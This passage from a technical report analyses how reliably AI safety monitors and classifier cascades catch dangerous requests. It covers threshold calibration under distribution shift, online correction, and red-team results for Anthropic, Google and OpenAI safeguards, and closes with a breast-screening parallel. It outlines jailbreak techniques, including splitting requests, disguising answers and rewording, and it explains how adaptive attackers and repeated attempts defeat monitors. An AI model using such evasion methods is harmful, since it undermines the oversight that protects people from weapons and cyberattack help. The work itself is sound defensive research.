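A single frozen threshold failed when attacks no longer produced the textual resemblance that the detector relied on. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing, and the threshold let through 4.8% of harmful targets on average and 60% in the worst case. Role-specific thresholds recalibrated on the new attacks brought the rate down to 0.04%, but the system then blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields. The experiment didn't test role-specific thresholds without recalibration,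 so how well they would have worked is unknown.

Frozen thresholds also failed when the researchers gradually added noise to the detector. With a single threshold, the rate of harmful targets rose from 1.7% to 5.7%, while with thresholds that the researchers kept recalibrating, it stayed between 0.1% and 0.5%. Recalibration restores the limit, but it requires labelled examples of the new attacks.

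Even without these changes, the role-specific system interfered with 31% of harmless fields. Agents completed 35% of their tasks with no defence, 25% when the system replaced suspicious values with trusted ones, and 10% when it rejected the whole call. The researchers estimated these figures from recorded runs, so the agents could not try another approach after the system intervened. Credential fields were too rare to have their own limit. All six models together supplied about 91, enough for a limit of about 3% but not 1%.

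### When the monitored model changes

Updating the monitored model can make a probe fail even if the traffic stays the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze the probes and then updated the models in 12 ways. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

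Detection could again fall sharply when AUROC fell only slightly. Across all the updates, the median AUROC of the probes for high-stakes requests fell by 0.014, but the median detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points, a loss that would not have been visible in normal operation.

Duan repaired the probes with little effort by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitting a mathematical map from the new activations to the old ones. Duan then applied the original probe to the converted activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, with success defined as recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70. That standard is too loose to certify a miss rate, so a company would still have to recalibrate the threshold.

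### Weighting the calibration set

When engineers reweight a calibration set to match a known change in traffic, the correct weight for an example x is the density ratio

r(x) = (probability of x in future traffic) / (probability of x in the calibration data)

Large weights make a calibration set less informative. Suppose the imaginary company has 2,995 dangerous examples, 30 of them about a topic that will soon account for half of all dangerous requests. Those 30 examples must receive half of the total weight. A common measure of effective sample size is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add to 1. By that measure, the 2,995 examples are equivalent to about 119 equally weighted ones. If the set contains no examples of the new topic, no weighting can make up for their absence.

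Engineers also rarely know the ratio. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that nobody can estimate it reliably for data as complex as prompts, and that very uneven weights can make a guarantee valid but useless. For a monitor, that would mean flagging nearly everything. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) avoids estimating the ratio by limiting how far a new AI system's behaviour may depart from the old one's. A company can limit its own model this way, but it can't limit how its users' behaviour changes.

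### Updating the threshold online

An online method needs no forecast of how the traffic will change. It raises the monitor's caution after each miss and lowers it slightly after each success. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply this rule to AI agents:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here λₜ is the level of caution at step t, ℓₜ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the target rate and η is the step size. Adding up the changes over T steps and dividing by ηT gives

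average loss − α = (λ_T₊₁ − λ₁) / (ηT)

If enough caution prevents all harm, λ cannot rise indefinitely, because it starts to fall as soon as the harm stops. The right-hand side therefore has an upper limit that shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the average loss ends up at or below the target. This result holds wherever the cases come from, even if an opponent chooses them. In tests with a misbehaving coding agent and with text-based games, the rates of harm closely matched the targets.

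In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested weighting and online updates separately and together. They created artificial data streams with abrupt changes and aimed to keep the share of cases above a risk threshold at 10%.

| Method | Violations overall | Violations just after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold never updated | 67% | 80% |
| Threshold set from recent cases | 15% | 31% |
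| Weighting by similarity | 14% | 30% |
| Recent cases and online update | 10% | 9% |
| Similarity, recent cases and online update | 10% | 9% |

On real model outputs that a classifier scored for toxic language, the fixed threshold had a violation rate of 14% just after a change, compared with about 10% or less for the online methods. The online update accounted for almost all of the improvement. Weighting by similarity changed the results by less than one percentage point, which Opoku and Banahene suggest is because similar prompts have similar topics, and topic is a weak guide to risk.

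The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so several misses in a row can still occur. The correction can also be slow. With a target of 0.1%, one miss raises caution by as much as 999 successes lower it. If the company updates only on dangerous exchanges and receives 100 a day, caution takes about ten days to return to its earlier level after a miss.

### Why online correction needs feedback

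Every test in the table revealed the true risk after each decision. In real use, a miss is a dangerous exchange the monitor has cleared as harmless, and a user who has just obtained dangerous help is unlikely to report it. If the system treats the lack of a report as a correct decision, the update rule steadily makes it less cautious.

Partial reporting makes a monitor look safer than it is. Suppose the target miss rate is 1% and the company learns of one miss in 20. The rule will settle at a reported miss rate of 1%, which means a true rate of 20%. If the company learns of fewer than one miss in 100, the monitor can appear to meet its target even while missing everything.

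Random checks can correct this bias. If staff check each case with a known probability q, they can divide each observed correction by q to account for unchecked cases, a method called inverse probability weighting. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, use it for feedback that arrives late or gets lost because an operator can follow only so many cases at once. They prove that the average risk still approaches the target, but more slowly as feedback becomes rarer.

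The wait is impractical when dangers are rare. At the imaginary company, staff who read 1,000 random cleared exchanges a day would find a missed danger about once every nine years. Wang and Simeone also assume that the outcome of a case becomes known if someone follows it for long enough, but the outcome of a request for help with a weapon may never become known.

*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that a system with late feedback may overcorrect, because it makes several more decisions before the feedback shows the effect of an update. Smaller updates reduce this risk but slow the response to a new attack.

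### Testing whether a guarantee still holds

A company may prefer to keep its threshold fixed and learn quickly when the guarantee has failed. If staff repeat an ordinary significance test every day, it will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead uses testing by betting, which lets staff check the results as often as they like.

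The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a little on each new case that the miss rate is above its limit α. After each case, it multiplies the money by

1 + b(ℓ − α)

where b is the size of the bet, chosen before the outcome is known, and ℓ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. If the true miss rate is at or below α, the bets make no profit on average. Ville's inequality then says that the money ever reaches 20 units with a probability of at most 5%. Staff can therefore treat 20 units as evidence that the guarantee has failed.

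The test can be fast when the outcomes are known. If the limit is 1% and the true miss rate has risen to 5%, the money reaches 20 units after roughly 70 dangerous cases on average with the best possible bets. But those cases must include the ones the monitor missed, so the company would need fresh red-team examples or some other source of labels.

The guarantee also depends on using the test correctly. The e-valuators that Schirmer and colleagues compared with simpler monitors rely on a similar test, which divides the probability of seeing the scores in a wrong answer by the probability of seeing them in a right one. E-valuators have to estimate this ratio from data, which may explain why one version exceeded its false-alarm limits.

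Tests without labels can detect that traffic has changed, but not whether the monitor is missing more violations. Opoku and Banahene measured how much each prompt differed from earlier ones. On one set of real outputs, this measure was nearly useless for predicting violations. On another, the most unusual prompts had fewer violations than the rest. Tests without labels can also miss an attack that changes only a handful of exchanges among 10 million others.

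### People who adapt to the monitor

Exchangeability fails when a person sees a refusal, changes the request and tries again. Each new request depends on the monitor's earlier decisions, while the calibration examples existed before anyone chose the threshold.

Repeated attempts raise a person's chance of getting past a monitor, even if the person learns nothing from the failures. If a monitor misses 0.1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a person who makes 700 has about a 50% chance of at least one success. Someone who learns from each refusal may need far fewer. If one person fails 999 times and then succeeds, the miss rate is 0.1% when counted by attempt and 100% when counted by person.

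Weighting and online correction offer little protection against an attacker, because weighting requires a forecast of what the attacker will try and online correction requires someone to report the attacks that succeed. Under a general bound quoted by Rahman and colleagues, a change in conditions can raise the risk above its limit by at most the total variation distance, the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event. An attacker who sends only requests unlike anything in the calibration set can push that distance to 1, and the bound then no longer rules out the monitor missing every attack.

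Rahman and colleagues tested a limited form of adaptation. The attacker chose the least detectable of several successful attacks from families absent from the calibration set. Role-specific thresholds let through no harmful targets, while a single threshold let through 3.6 to 6.5% of them. But the attacker chose from a short list and could not keep using the monitor's responses to refine a request.

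A company can recover a weaker guarantee by counting people instead of requests. It would freeze the monitor and let 59 independent testers attack it for as long as a real attacker might. If all 59 failed, the company could say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of similar attackers would succeed. This guarantee would hold only if the testers matched future attackers in skill, patience and knowledge. The attackers would also have to work separately, because once one published a method that worked, the others could copy it.

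## Company safeguards under attack and in live traffic

AI companies pay people to attack their safeguards and publish some of the results. The best-documented cascade in use is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026. It protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. A contest with cash rewards still found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Later testing showed that attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. The new system therefore uses an exchange classifier,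 which reads the answer together with the request.

Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of graduate-level science questions in a test set correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under another. Some misses are therefore less dangerous than others, though Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

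### How the cascade reaches a decision

A probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic trained from a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5. Each classifier produces a logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability of harm. The final score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

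Suppose the cascade flags an exchange when z is above zero. If the probe gives a logit of 2 (an 88% probability of harm), the second classifier can clear the exchange only with a logit below −2.4 (a probability of less than 8%).

Cunningham and colleagues found that errors were more independent between a probe and a classifier than between two classifiers, which is why combining a probe with a classifier helped. Weighting the two equally was close to the best choice. They chose the weights on the same attacks they used to measure success, so the measured gain may be slightly too large.

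The probe has to judge unfinished answers, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. An answer that turns dangerous in its last paragraph has the label "harmful" from the first word. Ordinary training would push the probe to treat its harmless opening as suspicious. The researchers avoid this by averaging the probe's logits over the latest 16 tokens (word fragments) and weighting the training error at each position t by

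w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

where z_t is the averaged logit and the sum runs over all positions s. A position with a logit of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a logit of −3. The harmless opening of a harmful answer then has almost no effect on training, while a confident alarm in a harmless answer is heavily penalized. That penalty matters because a single flag stops the rest of the answer.

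### Thresholds chosen from harmless conversations

Anthropic chose most of the thresholds to meet a false-alarm target. It tuned the older pair of classifiers and the first exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. In the cascade of two language models that followed, the second stage had the same target when run alone, but Anthropic set the first stage's threshold using known attacks. For the final cascade, Cunningham and colleagues give the weights and the resulting traffic figures but no rule for choosing the thresholds. None of the four systems has a formal limit on its miss rate.

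Even the false-alarm target did not hold in live use. Both the older pair and the exchange classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, but in live traffic the older pair flagged 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. The exchange classifier's flag rate fell by more than half when the source of conversations changed, and a threshold's miss rate could change as much.

The closest thing to a measured miss rate comes from a test on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges. With the 0.1% WildChat threshold, the best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. The researchers excluded red-teamers whose attacks had appeared in the training data. But they counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared, which they acknowledge may make the success rate too low. The attackers also could not adapt to the probe, because their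 attacks were recorded beforehand.

### Checking the cost

The cascade of two language models offers a test of the cost formula from earlier in the report. Its first stage cost about a third as much as its second and escalated about 10% of the traffic. With the second stage's cost set to 1, the formula gives

C = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%, the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Improving the second stage could therefore save little money, so the obvious step was to replace the first stage with something cheaper.

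A probe needs much less compute than a small separate classifier. The researchers estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the classifier needs about 8 billion. Because the probe adds so little, the total compute is roughly the escalation rate multiplied by the compute the second stage would use if it read everything. If the compute used by the older pair of classifiers is set at 100, the cascade of two models used 27.8, which implies about 64 for its second stage reading everything. A probe that escalates 5.5% should then bring the total to 3.5, which matches the reported figure.

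The paper attributes a threefold saving to the updated second-stage classifier alone, which does not match the other published figures. That saving would bring the exchange classifier's figure of 150 down to 50, but the other figures imply 64 for the updated classifier. Rounding may explain part of the gap.

### Three baselines for the refusal rate

Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, a figure from the 2025 paper on the first Constitutional Classifiers. A later implementation of the same design, with thresholds tuned on WildChat, had a refusal rate of 0.073% on different traffic. The new rate is about a third lower than that, but almost 40% higher than the 0.036% of the cascade of two language models.

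The four live rates also come from different periods, and the systems guarded different models. The final cascade's 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the result. Because the cascade did not refuse the exchanges it flagged, it gave users no reason to rephrase an innocent question or try another attack.

### How to read red-team counts

Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight questions about weapons and offered rewards of up to $35,000. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single method got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the counts by treating vulnerabilities as independent rare events.

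| System | Computing cost | Live refusal rate | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) |
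| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) |

The final cascade has the lowest vulnerability rate, but its interval runs from one in eight million attempts to one in 36,000, and all four intervals overlap.

Two systems can differ in robustness even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare them directly. The oldest system and the final cascade had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the final cascade received 22% of their combined attempts. If the two were equally robust, each vulnerability would have had a 22% chance of being found in the final cascade, and the chance of finding at most one of the 14 there would have been about 15%. The same calculation for other pairs gives these results.

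| Comparison | Chance of a result at least this good for the newer system if both were equally robust |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers and exchange classifier | 25% |
| Separate classifiers and cascade of two models | 11% |
| Separate classifiers and cascade with a probe | 15% |
| Cascade of two models and cascade with a probe | 51% |
| Separate classifiers and all three newer systems combined | 4.5% |

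The counts give some evidence that the newer systems are better as a group, though the 4.5% becomes 9% if a change in either direction counts as a difference. They provide almost no evidence about which newer system is best. At the same vulnerability rate, the final cascade would have had three or four vulnerabilities in 700,000 attempts. A result of 13 against 3 from equal numbers of attempts would have been much stronger evidence.

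At the same 95% confidence level, the final cascade is at most about 1.8 times as vulnerable per attempt as the oldest system, and it costs 3.5% as much. This large saving, with no sign of lost robustness, is a good reason for a company to switch to the cascade.

Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, showed testers sample questions with grading checklists, and paid more for universal methods and less for narrower ones. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and a model's own training to refuse affects the result. Expert testers working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two models, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The cascade's five listed vulnerabilities do not include these jailbreaks.

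A vulnerability rate also differs greatly from a miss rate. It divides the number of successful methods by everything the testers sent, including harmless experiments. It leaves out a method that gets five questions answered in full, although each answer is a miss. It counts a successful method once, no matter how often it works. Someone who needs 200,000 attempts to find a method may then use it 1,000 times without a refusal.

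The count of attempts also depends on the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from testers whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. The total would therefore omit a tester who rarely triggered the classifier.

Hours of testing are easier to interpret than numbers of attempts. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final cascade, and the one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find. They made 198,000 attempts, about 114 an hour, so many were probably small variations on one another, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the intervals in the table. The researchers also found that software bugs around the classifiers could work as jailbreaks, so testing a classifier alone can miss failures in the system that runs it.

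### Google's probes for Gemini

Google's two-threshold cascade checks requests for help with cyberattacks before Gemini answers. Unlike Anthropic's, it does not combine the second stage's result with the probe's score.

Kramár and colleagues found that length was a major difficulty. Training on long requests is expensive, so they trained on short ones, and existing probe designs then did badly on long ones. A probe that averages over all tokens can lose a 50-token harmful passage in a 10,000-token request, because the passage makes up only 0.5% of the average. Their MultiMax probe instead uses several scoring directions, called heads, and adds up the highest score each one gives to any token:

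score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Here y_j is the processed activation at token j and v_h is the direction for head h. A harmful passage keeps its full score however long the request is. Longer requests are also more likely to score high by chance, so the researchers also tested the probes on long harmless requests.

One of their cascades made fewer weighted errors than the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. That cost implies that the language model read about 2% of the requests, assuming that the probe cost almost nothing and that those requests were of average length. The researchers used their findings to put probes into Gemini products. They also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor, which is a serious limit because the system is meant to stop attackers.

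### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a safeguard whose first stage is a fast classifier that decides whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether the content falls into a dangerous category and blocks it if necessary.

This choice makes the first stage easier to test. Dangerous conversations are rare, but ordinary biology conversations are plentiful, so a company could easily collect the 2,995 examples needed for a 0.1% limit on missed biology. However, the limit would apply only to ordinary biology, and an attacker has a reason to hide the subject. The design also sends harmless biology conversations, such as students' homework questions, to the second stage, which uses more compute.

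The published results use recall, another name for the detection rate, and precision, the share of flags that are correct.

| Stage | What it has to recognise | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology among all conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous content among difficult biology cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recalls gives 80%, but this is not the cascade's detection rate. The topic classifier's 96% recall was measured on all biology, and its recall on dangerous biology could be higher or lower. The reasoning monitor was tested on a deliberately hard set, with borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Its precision would also differ in live traffic, where a far smaller share of cases is dangerous.

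By July 2026, the cascade also covered cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes added classifiers that read the activations of the two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family. In higher-risk uses, the system pauses the answer when it detects a suspicious pattern, and a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI reports that the whole cascade had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on a difficult test set.

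OpenAI reports recall separately for checking the user's prompt and checking the model's answer. If the overall recall counts a catch by either check on the same examples, comparing the figures shows how much the two checks' misses overlap.

| Subject | Missed in the prompt | Missed in the answer | Missed by both if errors were independent | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
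| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer lowered the miss rate by less than one percentage point. Multiplying the two checks' miss rates would have underestimated the combined miss rate by a factor of almost four.

### When outside testers try OpenAI's safeguards

Participants in a contest run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts against GPT-5 and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports, which fell into six groups. OpenAI reviewed ten examples from each group. Its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two turned out to be harmless.

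If the 58 examples were independent, this result would support an upper limit of about 5% on the miss rate with 95% confidence. But examples of the same attack method are not independent, and counting the six groups instead raises the limit to about 39%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with access to details of the monitor, then found a jailbreak that evaded every layer.

The institute had more success against the GPT-5.6 safeguards, finding universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. Unlike ordinary attackers, the testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see its decisions immediately. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

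OpenAI's automated search found a method that completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards. After further changes, the same method completed none. This result shows how well OpenAI blocked one known attack, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks the search did not find.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on the next model, which SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested together with its safeguards. The combined system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous family. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, though OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with software attacks.

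Testing only the complete system can hide a failure in one layer of safeguards. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model rarely refused one kind of dangerous biology request when the separate classifiers were off. With all safeguards on, every version refused, so a test of the full system alone would not have shown that the classifiers provided almost all the protection against those requests. OpenAI corrected the model after SecureBio reported the problem.

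Companies can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly set off its monitors and bans some of them. Suppose a monitor misses 0.1% of independent attempts and the company closes an account after five flags. An attacker then has about a 0.5% chance of success per account, and would need about 139 accounts for an even chance of getting past the monitor once. Without bans, the attacker could reach the same odds with about 700 attempts from one account. The benefit disappears if an attacker develops a method elsewhere that works on the first attempt.

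### What live traffic can reveal

In live traffic, the second stage of Anthropic's final cascade cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated. A company can use such figures to plan computing costs and estimate how often users will be refused, but they do not show which dangers the cascade missed.

Even a large rise in misses could go unnoticed. If the imaginary company's cascade began to miss 50 of the 100 daily dangers instead of 3, its daily count of flags would fall by only 47, and chance alone makes that count vary by about 70. A sudden rise in flags could come from more attacks or from harmless traffic, such as questions from a popular new chemistry course.

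Combining red-team results with traffic statistics does not solve the problem. The overall miss rate is

M = Σ w_k × m_k

where w_k is the share of dangerous traffic that uses attack type k and m_k is the miss rate for that type. Adversarial testing can measure m_k for the attacks that testers think of. It cannot measure w_k, because testers choose attacks for different reasons from real users. The probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed about 2% of attacks with known jailbreaks and 42% of the reworded ones. If one real attack in ten used rewording, it would miss 6% overall. If half did, it would miss 22%.

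Flagged traffic gives a distorted estimate of those shares. If traffic contained 100 attacks of each type, the probe would flag 98 known jailbreaks but only 58 reworded attacks, so reworded attacks would make up 37% of the correctly flagged attacks instead of 50%. A company could correct for this if it knew the miss rate for each type. But if the monitor always misses a type, there are no flags to correct, and the company would have to look for that type among cleared exchanges.

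## Breast screening trials in which software clears scans

Breast screening is the closest tested parallel to a monitoring cascade. Cancer is rare among the women screened, with about five to eight known cases per 1,000. The usual check is expensive because most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Software that scores each scan can act as a cheap first stage. Researchers can also learn of many of its misses, because a tumour that screening overlooks usually causes symptoms later that lead to a diagnosis.

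An interval cancer is a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that a doctor diagnoses before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. A programme with few interval cancers is probably missing little, but not every interval cancer is a reading mistake. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite studies in which 20 to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. The others were harder to see or may not have been there yet.

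### Clearing scans unread in Córdoba

The AITIC trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026), tested a true clearing stage on 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. A commercial program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. In the AI strategy, the program cleared every scan that scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. In parallel, two radiologists read every scan without software, as they normally would. These standard readings revealed some of the cancers in scans that the software had cleared.

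OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial, gives these results.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False positive rate | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 15% more cancers. The researchers tested whether it was non-inferior, meaning no more than 5% worse than standard reading in relative terms, a margin they had fixed in advance. It passed easily on detection but failed on recalls, which rose by 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 20.6%). There were about 220 extra recalls and 30 extra cancers found. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy, so the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis about as often as the usual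 ones.

Cleared scans never lead to a recall, so the extra recalls came from radiologists reading the remaining scans with the software's help. Córdoba also has no meeting where radiologists settle disagreements. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, the programme recalls a woman if either reader wants to, which is the "believe the positive" rule.

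The two strategies found 252 cancers. Both found 174, only the AI strategy found 54, and only standard reading found 24. Of those 24, the software had cleared 11 unread, and radiologists working with the software had dismissed the other 13. The first stage therefore lost 11 of 252 known cancers, or 4.4%, though allowing for chance the true share could be from about 2 to 8%. The second stage gained far more cancers than the first stage lost. The AI strategy as a whole beat standard reading in the trial, but clearing scans may still have caused some cancers to be missed, since radiologists who read every scan with the software's help might have found some of the 11.

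Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis scans, which combine several X-rays into a three-dimensional picture. That is about one known cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans, compared with one per 5,000 cleared ordinary mammograms. Radiologists can see more cancers in tomosynthesis, so the standard readings may have revealed more of the software's misses there. But the software may also be worse at reading these scans, in which case it would need a separate threshold for them.

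All these figures exclude cancers that both strategies missed, and estimating how many there were requires additional statistical methods. Interval cancers can't show which strategy was better either, because every woman was screened with both. Following the women for two years would still show how many of the 19,917 cleared scans were followed by an interval cancer.

### One radiologist on every low-risk scan in Sweden

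Sweden's MASAI trial also used Transpara, but not to clear scans. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The researchers randomly assigned each woman to this method or to standard double reading, so they could compare interval cancers as well. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up.

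| | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost exactly the same number of false alarms. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) also states that the method reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the evidence doesn't establish a reduction. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was 0.88 times the rate without AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.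 The method passed as non-inferior because the trial's margin allowed up to 20% more interval cancers.

Interval cancers are so rare that even 106,000 women were too few to confirm a reduction. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need almost 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming it. England's new trial of AI in breast screening will involve nearly 700,000 women in total over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

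The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. Gommers and colleagues divided the cancers found at screening by all the cancers known after two years, which was 338 out of 420 with AI-supported reading and 262 out of 355 with standard reading. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should contain about the same number of cancers. AI-supported reading found 76 more at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared during follow-up, so the AI group had 65 more known cancers in total. Some of these may have counterparts in the control group that the next screening will find. Others may be slow-growing tumours that would never have caused illness, and chance probably accounts for part of the gap. If the control group contained as many cancers as the AI group, standard reading had a sensitivity of about 63% instead of 74%.

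The trial's interim report also shows what would have happened if the software had cleared scans by the Córdoba rule. Single radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7, or about one per 5,000 scans. Clearing those scans would have missed six of the 244 cancers found at screening, or 2.5%. The true share may be higher, because the radiologists knew the score was low and may have looked less carefully. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the research team is now running the software on the control group's scans. This is a fairer test because two radiologists had already read those scans without seeing a score.

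The same threshold, a score of 7 or below, would have cleared 76% of scans in the Swedish interim report and 64% in Córdoba. Transpara's developers calibrated each of the ten scores to contain about a tenth of scans, so the expected share was about 70%. A programme that planned its staffing around 70% would have had fewer scans to read than expected in Sweden and more in Córdoba.

Gommers said that the trial does not support replacing radiologists, because every scan still needed at least one. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, suggests that current rules may also require a radiologist for every scan. The researchers interpret European guidelines on double reading and the EU's AI Act as letting a programme replace one of the two radiologists but not both, though they think the law might eventually allow software to read low-risk scans alone.

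### How the reference standard changes the miss rate

A miss rate depends on the reference standard, the method researchers use to decide who had cancer, because it determines which cancers they count. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers ran a program called Vara on more than a million Norwegian scans from 2004 to 2021. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers at screening, and another 1,812 had appeared as interval cancers. The researchers calculated how many of each kind the software would have cleared at four thresholds.

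| Share of scans cleared | Screen-detected cancers missed | Interval cancers missed | All known cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 18.9% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 1.8% | 34.5% | 9.4% |
| 80% | 3.4% | 46.3% | 13.3% |
| 90% | 7.1% | 61.6% | 19.8% |

If the software cleared the lowest-scoring 70% of scans, it would miss 107 of the cancers found at screening and 625 of the interval cancers. The combined miss rate is

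(107 + 625) / (5,977 + 1,812) = 732 / 7,789 = 9.4%

That is about five times the figure for screen-detected cancers alone, with the same software, threshold and scans. Interval cancers make up less than a quarter of the known cancers but 85% of the misses.

The first column of results looks so good because it includes only cancers that radiologists saw. Such a test set leaves out the cancers that are hardest for people to detect, many of which are evidently hard for the software to detect too. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes an earlier Swedish simulation, from which researchers concluded that software could clear many women's scans without missing any cancer that radiologists would have detected. That is the best possible result by this standard, but even if it is true, the software could still clear many interval cancers.

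Counting every interval cancer as a miss may overstate the miss rate, since no reader could have seen some of them. If only the 20 to 30% with highly suspicious signs on the earlier scan should count, and this share is the same among the cleared scans, the miss rate at the 70% threshold would be about 3.7 to 4.5%. It may be slightly lower, because the interval cancers with low scores were probably less visible than average.

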